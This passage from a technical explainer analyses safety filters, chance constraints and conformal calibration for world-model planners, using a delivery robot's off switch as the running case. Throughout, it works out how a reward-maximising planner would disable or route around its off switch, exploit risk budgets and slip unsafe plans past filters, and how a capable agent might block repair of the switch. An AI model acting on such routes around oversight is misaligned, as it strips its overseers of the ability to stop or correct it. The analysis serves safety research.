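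Without a margin, a small *α* makes the overshoot larger, even though it slows the robot down early. This is because *α* also sets how fast the filter brings the robot back, and at *α* = 0.1 the filter requires a correction of only a tenth of the overshoot per step. With *α* = 1, the robot could reach the edge in one move, but the same error would carry it only 0.5 m past.

### The general error margin

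The same reasoning works for any *h* that does not change too steeply. Suppose *h* has Lipschitz constant *L*, which means that its values at two states differ by at most *L* times the distance between the states. Suppose also that the real next state is always within *ε* of the predicted one. Then

*h*(next) ≥ predicted *h*(next) − *Lε*

A filter that enforces the ordinary condition on the prediction therefore guarantees only

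*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*) *h*(now) − *Lε*

If *h*(now) = −*Lε*/*α*, the right-hand side becomes −*Lε*/*α* + *Lε* − *Lε* = −*Lε*/*α*, so a system that starts at or above this level never falls below it. Adding *Lε* to the required prediction restores the guarantee that *h* ≥ 0, and planned movement towards the edge then stops at *h* = *Lε*/*α*. In the radio example, *L* = 1 because each metre changes *h* by one.

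*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gave an early result of this kind, showing that a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. Cosner derives the continuous-time counterpart, where the set expands by the steepness of *h* times the largest disturbance, divided by *ρ*. Both results assume that disturbances have a maximum size. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) can only bound the probability of failure over a limited time.

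*Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) proves the tightened condition and tests it in simulation on robots that push, tip and hop under a limit on contact force. The filter uses a simplified forecast of that force, which is sometimes too low. When a robot pressed on a box, the filter without a margin exceeded the limit almost as often as no filter (a violation rate of 34.5% against 39.8%), though by a far smaller amount. With the margin, the violations disappeared in all four systems. In two of them, the hopping robot and the one tipping a box, the robot also succeeded at its task with the margin but failed with the filter without a margin.

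The weak point is how the margin is estimated. Lee and colleagues explain that an exact error bound is generally unavailable, so they estimate one from simulated runs near the edge of the safe set. In the pushing task, a margin that covered 85% of the observed errors still left a violation rate of 2%, while one that covered 90% left no violations. As they acknowledge, a margin estimated this way holds only for conditions like those in the sample.

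### The assumptions, and the off switch

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The designers know the system's dynamics, or at least a limit on the error in the predictions.
- The system can measure its state.
- *h* ≥ 0 matches the condition that the designers care about.
- An action that meets the barrier condition is always available.

Cosner warns that assumptions like these rarely hold outside the laboratory, and that breaking them can lead to false confidence and catastrophic failures. The radio example meets them fairly well, because engineers can test how far a signal carries and how much the wheels slip, and a position sensor gives the distance. Sensor error also matters less than prediction error. If the robot misjudges its current position by up to 1 m, the worst case without a margin grows from 105 m to 106 m, whereas each extra metre of prediction error would add 10 m.

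Availability is already less certain. If the robot is 80 m out, moving outward at 10 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop and will end up at 105 m whatever the filter does. The designers can fix this by subtracting the braking distance:

*h* = 100 − distance − (outward speed)²/4

This version is already at −5 in the example, so a filter that had used it from the start would have slowed the robot earlier. Other conflicts are harder to foresee. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter's quadratic program can have no solution when the safety condition requires more than the motors can deliver. An off switch can also fail for reasons unrelated to the robot. If the transmitter's battery weakens and its range drops to 70 m, a robot at 80 m is now outside the safe set, and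 it may be unable to meet the condition in a single step.

Most conditions that matter for oversight fit these assumptions much less well than radio range does. For example, the working-switch condition, that a stop command would take effect, is either true or false. If *h* is 1 when the condition is true and −1 when it is false, then starting from a working switch, the barrier condition requires *h*(next) ≥ 1 − *α*. Only *h*(next) = 1 satisfies this, whatever the value of *α*, so the barrier only bans the step that disables the switch. The filter lets the delivery robot go right up to the button and intervenes only when the robot is about to press it.

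The invariance proof still works here if the model correctly predicts the effect of the press, but the designers lose the error margin. One wrong forecast about the switch makes the predicted *h* wrong by 2, so a margin large enough to cover it would require a predicted *h* of at least 3 − *α*. No state has such a value, so the filter would reject every action.

The designers can restore a gradual warning by measuring something else, such as the distance to the button. If *h* = distance to the button − 2 m, the robot has to slow down as it approaches and stay at least 2 m away. But this protects only that button. A cable the robot could unplug, or a worker it could ask to press the button, would also need a barrier function, so the designers again end up with an incomplete list.

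People are the hardest part to bound. Suppose the designers want at least a 90% chance that the operator would respond to an alarm within ten seconds, and define *h* as that chance minus 0.9. Even a perfectly attentive operator gives *h* = 0.1. With *α* = 0.1 and a margin *ε* for prediction error, the filter can accept an action in that best case only if

0.1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 + *ε*

which means that *ε* can be at most 0.01. The world model would have to predict the operator's response rate to within one percentage point, in every situation the robot might bring about. Setting *α* = 1 relaxes this to ten points, which still seems optimistic for an operator who may be tired, new to the job or talking to someone. Friction and motor power limit how far a wheel can slip in one step, and it is hard to see what would supply a similar limit for an operator's attention.

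Measuring the state is difficult for the same reason. A camera can show where the robot is, but not whether a stop command would work, because the command has not been given. A regular test signal could check the radio link and perhaps the stopping mechanism, but not whether the operator is watching or would recognise a reason to press the switch.

### Barrier functions on latents

So far *h* has been a function of the real state, such as a position in metres, but a world model predicts latents. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) establishes when a barrier function on latents also protects the real system.

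Their measure of model error compares two ways of reaching the next latent. One lets the real system take a step and then encodes the result. The other encodes the current state and lets the latent dynamics model predict the step. The error *γ* is the largest distance between the two answers over all the states under consideration. If *h* has Lipschitz constant *L* on the latents, the states whose latents satisfy

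*h* ≥ −*Lγ*/*α*

form a forward-invariant set. This is the radio formula with *γ* in place of *ε*, and the margin grows in direct proportion to the latent prediction error. For the result to mean anything, this enlarged set must contain only latents that no unsafe state produces. A margin for model error does not secure that by itself, since it covers only the part of safety that the latent represents, as *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) stresses.

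Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate the theorem's continuous-time version on two cars that must stay 4.5 units apart. The encoder reduces six numbers, the position and heading of each car, to three: the difference in position and the heading of the controlled car. An unmodelled disturbance pushes the cars together with its full strength of 1. With *L* = 1 and *α* = 2 (in continuous time *α* is a rate and may exceed 1), the required margin is 1/2, so the filter uses a minimum separation of 5 units. In the simulation, the controlled car reached its target without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other car. However, Lutkus and colleagues wrote the encoder and the latent dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and they knew the size of the disturbance because they had chosen it.

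Their other experiment does use a learned world model, but the task is to balance a pole on a cart rather than to enforce a barrier. A function *V* measures how far the system is from rest. The algebra is the same with the signs reversed, so model error leaves a region around the resting point where further improvement is not guaranteed. The estimated model error was only 0.0183, but *V* was steep (*L* = 25.6), so the formula put the edge of that region at *V* = 3.13. The theory gave no guarantee beyond *V* = 6.71. A direct calculation along simulated runs gave 1.93 instead of 3.13, so the formula was somewhat pessimistic, but a seemingly negligible model error still removed a large part of the guarantee.

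The error figure was itself an estimate. The theorem requires the largest error over all relevant states, whereas training reduces the average error over recorded data. Lutkus and colleagues checked a grid of points, which they acknowledge is not a rigorous verification. This is feasible for a cart whose state is four numbers, but impractical when the input is camera images of a warehouse.

A learned safety estimate adds its own errors to those of the world model. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger errors in latent prediction or in the network that estimates future safety costs leave a smaller safety margin after each step. Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function and a controller together for a pendulum and a simple car, using a loss that penalises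 violations of the barrier condition at sampled latents. A low loss is some evidence that the condition holds at other latents, but does not prove it.

### A learned barrier on a real robot

The strongest practical evidence comes from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), which tested a filter called LatentCBF on a robot arm. It addresses a problem similar to the one with the off switch. People can easily label a camera image as "spilled" or "not spilled", but they can't easily give a number for how close the robot is to a spill. The output of a network trained on such labels jumps between extremes at the boundary between safe and failed states, and a barrier function built from it gives nearly every action the same high value until failure is imminent. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) makes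 a similar case for training a signed, unbounded barrier function instead of a classifier, because its slope stays informative away from the boundary.

Nakamura and colleagues keep the yes-or-no labels but add a training penalty that discourages steep slopes between safe and failed examples. They also train the barrier on actions from both the task policy and a cautious backup policy, because the filter must evaluate both. At run time, the filter samples thousands of actions, discards those that fail the barrier condition, and picks the remaining action closest to the one the robot was going to take. If none passes, the backup policy takes over.

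In a simulated driving task with two obstacles, the unfiltered policy avoided a collision in 41% of runs and the filtered policy in all 100. An older kind of filter, which switches abruptly to the backup policy, was just as safe, but the new filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average. When the barrier function lacked the smoothness penalty, they were only 13% smaller.

The arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, over 60 trials from three starting positions:

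| | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Abrupt switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Smoothness thus made the filter more useful but not safer, since all three filters prevented every spill. However, only 40 of the trials tested LatentCBF's ability to prevent spills, because from one starting position the robot never spilled even without a filter. Forty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of around 7%. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee. The filter contains a small allowance for learning errors, but they chose its size by hand rather than deriving it from a bound like *Lγ*. They also report that the filter sometimes pushed the robot into unfamiliar situations, where a learned model's errors are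 hardest to bound.

Designers could try the same training on images labelled "stop command worked" and "stop command failed". Whether that would produce an early warning depends on what visibly changes before the failure. A bag tilts visibly before it spills, but a robot beside a disable button looks much the same whether it is about to press the button or walk past. A smooth barrier function might therefore learn to keep the robot away from that button, yet give no warning about a way of disabling the switch that was absent from the labelled images.

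## Chance constraints: limiting the probability of interference

A barrier function's error margin depends on a maximum error, which operators and many physical disturbances don't have. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a rule that the constraint must never fail makes the planner extremely cautious or leaves it with no acceptable plan. Engineers then limit the probability of failure instead:

*P*(constraint broken) ≤ *δ*

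This is a chance constraint, and *δ* is the risk that the designers accept. For an off switch, the constraint might be that a stop command would take effect. The formula means little until the designers say what period it covers, because a 1% limit per step, per plan or over the robot's working life allows very different amounts of total risk.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of disabling the switch, independently of the others. The switch survives 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

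Designers use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, to derive a limit for each step from a limit on the whole plan. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A limit of *δ* over *N* steps therefore holds if each step's risk is at most *δ*/*N*. For 1% over 100 steps, that is 0.01% per step. The steps don't need to be independent.

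Adding up the per-step risks can greatly overstate the risk for the whole trip. Suppose a faulty transmitter cuts the radio link either for a whole trip or not at all. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the risk is 1% at every step and 1% for the trip, but the sum over 100 steps is 100%. Wang and Gros (2021) show in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that on long missions the per-step limit gets so close to zero that it is practically a hard constraint. A robot that makes one decision per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for five years makes 36 million decisions. A 1% limit over that working life, divided evenly, allows a risk of about 3 in 10 billion per decision.

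Designers need not split the allowed risk equally across steps. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), the planner distributes it to optimise its objective. A delivery robot would allocate almost none of the risk to the open warehouse and nearly all of it to the few steps where taking risk saves the most time.

### Replanning renews the limit

A limit that applies to each plan separately resets every time an MPC planner replans. A thousand replannings, each with a 0.1% risk of violation, give a 63% chance of at least one violation, the same as a hundred steps at 1%.

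*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how replanning can raise the total risk above the intended limit, using the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves. A car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph, and the same chance if it takes the second at 90 mph. Both curves are safe at 70 mph. The designers want at most a 10% chance of a crash on the whole track. The planner uses all of this allowance by taking the first curve at 100 mph, and plans to take the second at 70. If the car survives the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and takes the second at 90. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, although every plan met its limit. In the worst case, a planner that looks *N* steps ahead can incur *N* times the intended risk.

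Their remedy is a running risk budget. After each action, the program subtracts the risk just taken, including the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. When every new plan would exceed the remaining budget, the vehicle brakes. Wang and Gros propose a different rule for missions with a known end. From the current state, each new plan must be at least *γ* times as likely as the old plan to finish the mission safely, where *γ* is at most 1. The final guarantee is the initial probability of safety multiplied by all the *γ*s. Keeping the old plan always satisfies the rule, so the planner always has an option, but it has to plan to the end of the mission.

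### A limit that the planner will use up

Huang and colleagues tested their risk budget on a simulated truck at a junction. With a budget of 1%, the truck collided in 1.0% of 1,000 runs. They take the match as a sign that the planner used all the risk it was allowed in order to improve its objective. A planner that maximises reward will use risk up to *δ* whenever that increases reward, though its designers may expect the robot to rarely come near that limit.

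The problem is worse for an off switch. The truck takes risks to save time, and a collision is no help to it. A disabled switch, by contrast, raises the expected reward. Suppose the delivery robot can walk the direct route so close to a disable button that it presses it with probability *q*, without taking any extra steps. The direct route was worth 21.5 points with a working switch, and is worth 43 without one:

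(1 − *q*) × 21.5 + *q* × 43 = 21.5 + 21.5*q*

The return rises with *q*, so the planner chooses *q* = *δ*. At a 1% limit the gain is only about 0.2 points, but the planner will choose between two otherwise equal plans on any gain, however small.

A disabled switch also stays disabled until someone repairs it, whereas a truck that scrapes a trailer on one run can be just as safe on the next. If each delivery has a 1% chance of disabling the switch and nobody repairs it, an average of 37 of the first 100 deliveries would end with the switch disabled. If a technician checks and repairs it after every ten deliveries, the average falls to about 5. These inspections take little work, and they help as long as the robot can't interfere with them too.

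That assumption may not hold for a more capable agent. If the agent can use a period without oversight to make sure that nobody restores the switch, one success ends all later correction. The probability of even one violation over the agent's working life then matters more than the average rate. It is not obvious that any failure rate considered acceptable for collisions would be acceptable here.

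Setting *δ* to zero does not solve the problem. If the radio link fails by itself once in 10,000 trips, any limit below 0.01% per trip rules out every plan, perhaps including standing still. The designers could instead limit only the risk that a plan adds to some baseline, but choosing the baseline is again a problem.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

To enforce any of these limits, the planner needs a number for *P*. It can simulate a plan *N* times with random disturbances and count the violations. Zero violations do not prove that the risk is zero. A plan with a true violation rate of *p* passes *N* simulations without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*. So *N* clean simulations show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*N*:

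| Simulations without a violation | Rate they can rule out |
|---|---|
| 512 | above 0.6% |
| 2,048 | above 0.15% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% |

An MPPI planner that draws 512 samples usually simulates 512 different plans once each, which reveals very little about any one plan's risk. Even if it ran all 512 simulations on a single plan, it could support a limit no lower than 0.6% on the probability of interference. Checking 512 candidate plans against a limit of 0.01% would take about 15 million simulations per round.

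Choosing among the candidates weakens the test further. Suppose the limit is 1%, so that each plan must pass 300 simulations, and all 512 candidates really carry a 2% risk. Each has only a 0.2% chance of passing, but there is a 70% chance that at least one passes by luck, and the planner can then choose it.

More computing power can reduce these errors, but it can't correct an inaccurate world model. The simplest world models predict a single next latent for each action, so simulating a plan 30,000 times gives the same result every time. Adding random noise produces a spread of outcomes, but that spread is accurate only if the designers know how wrong the model is. A model trained on recordings in which the stop command always worked may predict a working switch in every simulation, and running more simulations would only make that wrong estimate look more certain.

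### A learned probability inside MPPI

Another approach is to train a network to estimate the probability directly. MPPI averages its sampled plans instead of picking the best one, and gives each plan the weight exp(−*J*/*λ*). Here *J* is the plan's predicted cost and *λ*, the temperature, sets how strongly the average favours cheap plans. Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, multiply this weight by the estimated probability that the plan meets its constraints:

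weight = exp(−*J*/*λ*) × *P*(constraints met)

The estimate comes from a Bayesian neural network, which outputs a prediction and its uncertainty. Let *μ* be the predicted value of the constraint, where values of zero or below are acceptable, and *σ* its standard deviation. The probability of satisfying the constraint is then Φ(−*μ*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A plan can lose weight because the network predicts a violation or because its prediction is uncertain.

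This rule has no *δ*. Multiplying the weight by *P* has the same effect as adding a penalty of −*λ* log *P* to the cost, and this penalty is finite unless *P* is zero. A plan with a 1% chance of meeting the constraints gets a penalty of 4.6*λ*. In the original delivery example, the route over the button scores 17.5 points higher than the direct route. If *λ* is one point, the button route still gets the larger weight unless the network's estimate of the chance that it is permissible is below about 1 in 40 million. A true 1% chance constraint would reject the route whatever the reward. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) also turns its chance constraint into collision-risk penalties within each plan's cost, so a method's name does not reliably show whether it enforces a limit.

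Ezeji and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a target past 3 to 15 obstacles, some of them moving. The drone reached the target in every scenario, while a version of MPPI with a fixed penalty for violations never did. Compared with a version that discards unsafe samples, the method kept farther from stationary obstacles when there were few of them and had fewer collisions in the hardest scenarios, but its control was slower. These comparisons rank the methods but don't provide a violation rate to compare with a chosen *δ*.

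Ezeji and colleagues trained the network on data from 1,000 simulated flights, but on flights it had not seen, it explained only 8% of the variation in constraint violations (*R*² = 0.08). This is probably partly because its inputs included the drone's state and planned controls but not the positions of the obstacles. They consider the network accurate enough for weighting plans, and the drone's performance provides some support for this. But it is too inaccurate to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. They also suggest a separate guard that switches the drone to a simpler, verified mode when *P* falls below a certified bound. That would be closer to a real limit, if somebody could certify the bound.

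### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

Conformal calibration avoids the need for an accurate network by checking its output against real failures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a safety filter as follows:

1. Train a network to give each proposed action a danger score, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect *n* unsafe actions that the network did not see in training.
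3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Compute *δ*(*n* + 1), round it down to a whole number *k*, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score.
5. In use, refuse every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With the experiment's 598 unsafe cases and *δ* = 2%, *k* is 11. Only ten of the recorded unsafe actions, those the network scored as most harmless, fall below the threshold. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

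The method works however bad the network is. A poor network gives many unsafe actions low scores, which lowers the threshold, so the filter refuses more safe actions. The method needs at least 1/*δ* − 1 unsafe cases, or 99 for a 1% limit and 9,999 for 0.01%. For an off switch, each case would be a recorded action that made a stop command fail. Engineers could stage thousands of these in a simulator, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator rather than the real system.

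The guarantee also limits only the probability that the filter accepts an action, given that the action is unsafe, and only on average over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a filter that accepts unsafe actions more often. Even if the filter accepts each unsafe action with probability 1%, a planner that proposes a new one at each of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the filter's errors are independent. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold during use, bounds only the long-run average error rate.

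### When the planner chooses the cases

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the recorded cases and the new case come from the same source. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but plans selected by an optimiser generally don't.

Suppose a planner screens every candidate plan with a filter that lets through 1% of unsafe plans. If 500 of the candidates are unsafe, about five pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99% if the errors are independent. If unsafe plans also score higher than safe ones, as plans that disable the switch do, the planner carries out one of the unsafe plans that passed. The robot therefore disables the switch almost every time, even though the filter's error rate is only 1% per unsafe plan.

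*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that conformal guarantees no longer hold once they are used to select a policy, because selection favours policies whose risk is underestimated. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and leave extending it to actions proposed by a planner for future work.

Prinster and colleagues offer a repair that starts from a safe policy with a known record and limits how many times more likely the new policy may be to take any given action. Data from the safe policy, reweighted by these ratios, determine how high the limit can be. If the safe policy never presses the button that disables the off switch, the new policy can't press it either, because any multiple of zero is zero. But the limit applies to individual actions, so the new policy could still take a series of ordinary actions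 that ends with the operator out of reach. The method also requires the probability that each policy takes each action, which is simple to get from a language model but awkward to get from a planner that searches. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules.

The same circularity arises when a plan changes how people behave. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) considers a car among pedestrians. The planner chooses a route using an error bound on its pedestrian forecasts, but the pedestrians react to the route, so the bound may no longer hold. An operator watching a robot may react to its plan in much the same way.

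The designers assume a limit *d* on how far the car's behaviour can shift the distribution of forecast errors. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. To keep the failure limit at *δ*, they calibrate to the stricter level *δ* − *d*. If *δ* is 5% and *d* is 2%, they calibrate to 3%. If *δ* is 1% and *d* is still 2%, the stricter level is negative, so no threshold can guarantee the limit. The simulated car succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs, but the guarantee allows almost no shift when *δ* is very small.

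*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives more weight to recent data, which helps when conditions drift gradually, as in its examples of electricity demand and elections. But a planner that switches to a new way of avoiding shutdown causes a sudden change, for which there may be no recent data.

### A calibrated planner that works from images

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest combination of these tools with a learned world model. Its planner receives only camera images. The method compares the world model's predictions with recorded outcomes and uses conformal calibration to draw a region around each predicted latent that should contain the true one. To keep the failure probability of a *T*-step plan below a limit *δ*, it calibrates each step to a failure probability of *δ*/*T*, since the union bound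 limits the plan's total to the sum over its steps.

The planner then works out how the errors could spread over the plan, given the corrections the robot will make along the way. This produces a tube of possible latents around the predicted path. A separate classifier, with its own calibration, marks latents as safe or unsafe, and every latent in the tube must be marked safe. The tube must also stay in a region that contains 90% of the calibration latents, to keep the plan out of unfamiliar situations. MPPI drafts each plan using 512 or 2,048 samples, and a gradient-based optimiser refines it under the constraints.

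Nath and colleagues tested this in simulation from 35 starting points per task. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The percentages are runs without a violation:

| | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Constraint on the predicted path only | 100% | 31% | 69% |
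| Constraint on the whole tube | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The middle row already includes the rule about staying in familiar territory, so the gain in the last row comes from allowing for prediction error. This allowance did little harm to task performance, since the full method also reached the goal safely more often than the others on the cube and rope tasks. This is good evidence that calibrated margins make a learned world model much safer to plan with.

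The guarantee is much weaker than the results. Nath and colleagues set the error level at 10% for the arm and cube and at 40% for the rope, so the robot's actual behaviour explains the rope's perfect record more than the bound does. Their theorem covers the tube for a single plan and doesn't account for the classifier's errors. A 10% limit on a ten-step plan allows 1% per step, so over a run of 100 steps the union bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The test is also small for assessing the safety of an off switch, since 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%.

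The theorem assumes that prediction errors during use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the movements are similar in both, and the rule about familiar latents helps keep them similar. But the calibration data come from the same expert demonstrations used to train the models, and a model's errors tend to be smaller on such data than on plans it generates itself. None of the demonstrations came from a system looking for a way around the constraint.

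## How a sampling-based planner enforces a constraint

A planner can test plans against a barrier condition or a chance constraint, but the effect depends on where the program applies the test. The planner can lower a failing plan's score, discard the plan, or rank it below every plan that passes. It can also correct the chosen action before the robot moves, or build the correction into the simulation so that no simulated plan fails. Some of these methods still let a large enough reward outweigh the constraint, and others can leave the planner with no plan to carry out.

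### CEM and MPPI step by step

Both planners keep a current best guess at the plan, in the form of a mean action *μ*ₜ for each step *t*. A decision then runs as follows:

1. Draw *N* candidate plans by adding random noise to the means, so that candidate *i* takes the action *a*ₜⁱ = *μ*ₜ + *ε*ₜⁱ at step *t*.
2. Run each candidate through the world model and compute its cost *J*ᵢ, which is its score with the sign reversed, so that lower is better.
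3. Update the means.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then carry out the first action.
5. Shift the remaining means forward by one step and use them as the starting guess for the next decision.

The methods differ in step 3. CEM keeps the *K* cheapest candidates, called the elites, and sets the mean and the variance of its next samples to theirs:

*μ*ₜ ← (1/*K*) Σ *a*ₜⁱ

*σ*ₜ² ← (1/*K*) Σ (*a*ₜⁱ − *μ*ₜ)²

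Both sums run over the elites. As the elites grow more alike, the variance shrinks and the search narrows.

MPPI uses all the candidates and gives the cheap ones more weight. Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, write the update as

*w*ᵢ = exp(−(*J*ᵢ − *J*_min)/*λ*)

*μ*ₜ ← *μ*ₜ + Σ *w*ᵢ *ε*ₜⁱ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *J*_min is the cost of the cheapest candidate. Subtracting it keeps the numbers manageable without changing the result. At a temperature *λ* of 1, a plan that costs 2 points more than the cheapest gets a weight of 0.14, and one that costs 10 points more gets 0.00005.

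Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, derive the exponential by finding the distribution of plans that minimises the expected cost plus *λ* times the distribution's divergence from pure noise. The solution weights each plan by exp(−*J*/*λ*), and MPPI moves its means towards the average of that distribution.

Practical versions mix CEM and MPPI. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) ran both for six rounds per decision and kept the best eighth of the samples each round. CEM averaged the kept samples equally, while MPPI weighted them by score.

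The average of several safe plans can be unsafe. Suppose a disable button lies straight ahead of the robot, and two candidate plans steer around it at equal cost, one to the left (−1) and one to the right (+1). Both update rules then give a mean of 0, which takes the robot straight over the button. The planner therefore has to test the averaged plan as well as the samples. Younger's planners carried out the mean only if its simulated path passed the test, and otherwise used the best sampled plan. Rabiee and Hoagg always use the first action of the lowest-cost sample.

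### A penalty in the score

The simplest way to discourage a violation is to subtract a penalty *M* from the score of any plan that contains one. A penalty of 100 points keeps the delivery robot away from the disable button when the parcel is worth 50 points, but not when it is worth 500.

A finite penalty can still be enough under some conditions. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove one such result for a game between an AI and a human. At each step the AI either acts on its own or asks the human, and the human either trusts the AI or oversees it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human's decision can replace the AI's action or shut the AI down. Both players receive the same reward, which consists only of losses: *M* for an unsafe action, *c*_ask for each question and *c*_over for each act of oversight. Later losses are discounted by a factor of *γ* per step.

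The theorem assumes that every unsafe policy commits a violation with probability at least *η*. It then compares two totals:

- A safe policy never pays the penalty. Even if the AI asks and the human oversees at every step, they lose at most (*c*_ask + *c*_over)/(1 − *γ*).
- An unsafe policy loses at least *ηM*.

The best policy is therefore safe if

*M* > (*c*_ask + *c*_over) / ((1 − *γ*)*η*)

With costs of 0.1 each and *γ* = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 20 if every unsafe policy is certain to violate the constraint, and 2,000 if the probability of a violation can be as low as 1%.

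However, the proof has a gap because it counts every violation at the full penalty, although the game discounts later losses. At *γ* = 0.99, a violation after 500 steps incurs only 0.7% of the penalty. A penalty of 21 would satisfy the formula when *η* = 1, but the discounted loss from that violation would be about 0.14, less than the 0.2 loss for a single overseen question at the start. If that question were the only way to avoid the violation, the best policy would be unsafe. The theorem holds if *η* refers to a suitably discounted probability, which is much harder to keep large when the consequences of an action come late.

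The theorem has two other limitations for a planner. The shared reward contains no task reward, so the threshold doesn't depend on the value of the parcel. A planner that also earns task reward needs a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever it could gain by interfering. The minimum probability *η* is also a strong assumption. In a finite list of fixed policies, the smallest probability of a violation among the unsafe ones is above zero. But a robot that can pass a button at any distance may have no such minimum, because it can always choose a path with a slightly smaller chance of pressing it.

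Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, shows what happens without the minimum. A safe action earns nothing. A risky one earns *G* with probability 1 − *ε*, and otherwise breaks the rule and costs *M*. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever

*ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*)

If a shortcut past the button saves 4 points, a planner with a penalty of 100 accepts any risk below 3.8%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers this threshold to 0.04%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Besanson instead proposes counting violations separately from reward and setting their permitted probability to zero, which makes the size of *G* irrelevant. The two results are consistent because Overman and Bayati assume that the very small risks that Besanson's example depends on don't occur.

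Penalties can also fail in a sampling-based planner when every candidate in a batch breaks the constraint. If each candidate loses the same 100 points, the penalty cancels in MPPI, because it appears in both *J*ᵢ and *J*_min, and leaves the ranking unchanged in CEM. Either planner then updates its plan as if the constraint did not exist, however large the penalty is. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation avoids this, because it still favours milder violations.

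### Rejecting samples

A planner can instead discard every candidate that fails the test. A high reward can then no longer offset a violation, but the planner has to find a candidate that passes.

If half the possible actions are safe at each step, independently of the others, a 10-step plan is safe with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The chance of finding a safe plan falls quickly as plans get longer:

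| Steps in the plan | Safe share of random plans | Chance that 512 samples include a safe plan | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | nearly 100% | 95 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39% | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | about 3.1 million |

Each extra step doubles the number of samples needed. Shorter plans are easier to find but give less warning, because a five-step simulation cannot show that the robot will be out of the operator's reach at step eight.

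The calculation understates how many plans pass in a working planner, which draws new samples around its previous plan instead of starting from scratch. The result also depends on how much the constraint forbids. If 99% of actions are safe at each step, about 90% of random 10-step plans pass, so rejection wastes few samples. This is probably the case for a ban on pressing one button, because few random action sequences press it. A broader condition, such as staying where the operator can always stop the robot within two steps, might allow few plans in a crowded building. The constraints with the fewest loopholes may therefore be the hardest to enforce by rejection.

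### Ranking violators last

Constrained CEM changes how the planner chooses its elites. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a version in which each candidate has a predicted reward and a predicted safety cost. Only candidates whose cost is below a threshold can become elites, and the planner picks the highest-scoring of these.

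Unlike plain rejection, Younger's version still guides the search when no plan in a batch is safe. It ranks every safe plan above every violating one. If none is safe, it ranks the plans by the total amount by which they miss the barrier condition, and the next round samples around those that miss it by the least. This may lead to a safe plan that the first batch missed.

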